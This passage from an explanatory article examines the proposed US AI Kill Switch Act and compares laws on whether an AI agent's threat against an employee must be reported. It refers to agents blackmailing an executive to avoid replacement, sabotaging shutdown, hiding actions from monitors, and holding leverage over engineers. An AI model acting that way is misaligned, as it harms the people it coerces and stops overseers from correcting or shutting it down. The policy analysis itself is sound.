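The AI Kill Switch Act would come closest of any bill to covering an attempt at coercion. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It had not passed as of December and, like the Hawley-Murphy bill, will lapse in January unless it does.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models. The secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", starting with milder steps such as disabling one capability. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic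 damage. The bill would also make reporting of serious failures or unexpected behaviour mandatory, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident*.

An agent that blackmails an executive to prevent its own replacement is arguably both resisting shutdown and pursuing an unintended goal. The developer might therefore have to report it even if nobody died, depending largely on how officials interpret those two triggers. The case is less clear for the agent in the California example, which acted only to save a software project.

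| Law | Status in December 2026 | Would someone have to report a threat to one employee? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No, though a separate duty to report serious incidents might apply |
| California SB 53 | In force | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Possibly, if the threat was meant to prevent a shutdown |

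The bill would cover only systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only at companies that offer them to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would exempt personal and non-commercial uses, so its duties wouldn't apply to an operator like Rathbun's, though they might apply to a company whose model he used.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the act quickly enough. He also expects companies to do no more than it requires and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is convincing for blackmail, because an office agent can make a threat and carry it out within an afternoon, and the employer can switch it off long before the government has consulted anyone. The act's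 fines of up to $2 million a day might still persuade developers to keep a working off switch, which an employer could then ask them to use.

The order would go to the company, whose staff would have to carry it out. If the agent held leverage over the engineer responsible, the government would face the same problem as an employer with a frightened manager. The company would also have to keep the order out of any mail the agent could read, so that the agent didn't learn of its shutdown the way Johnson's agent did.
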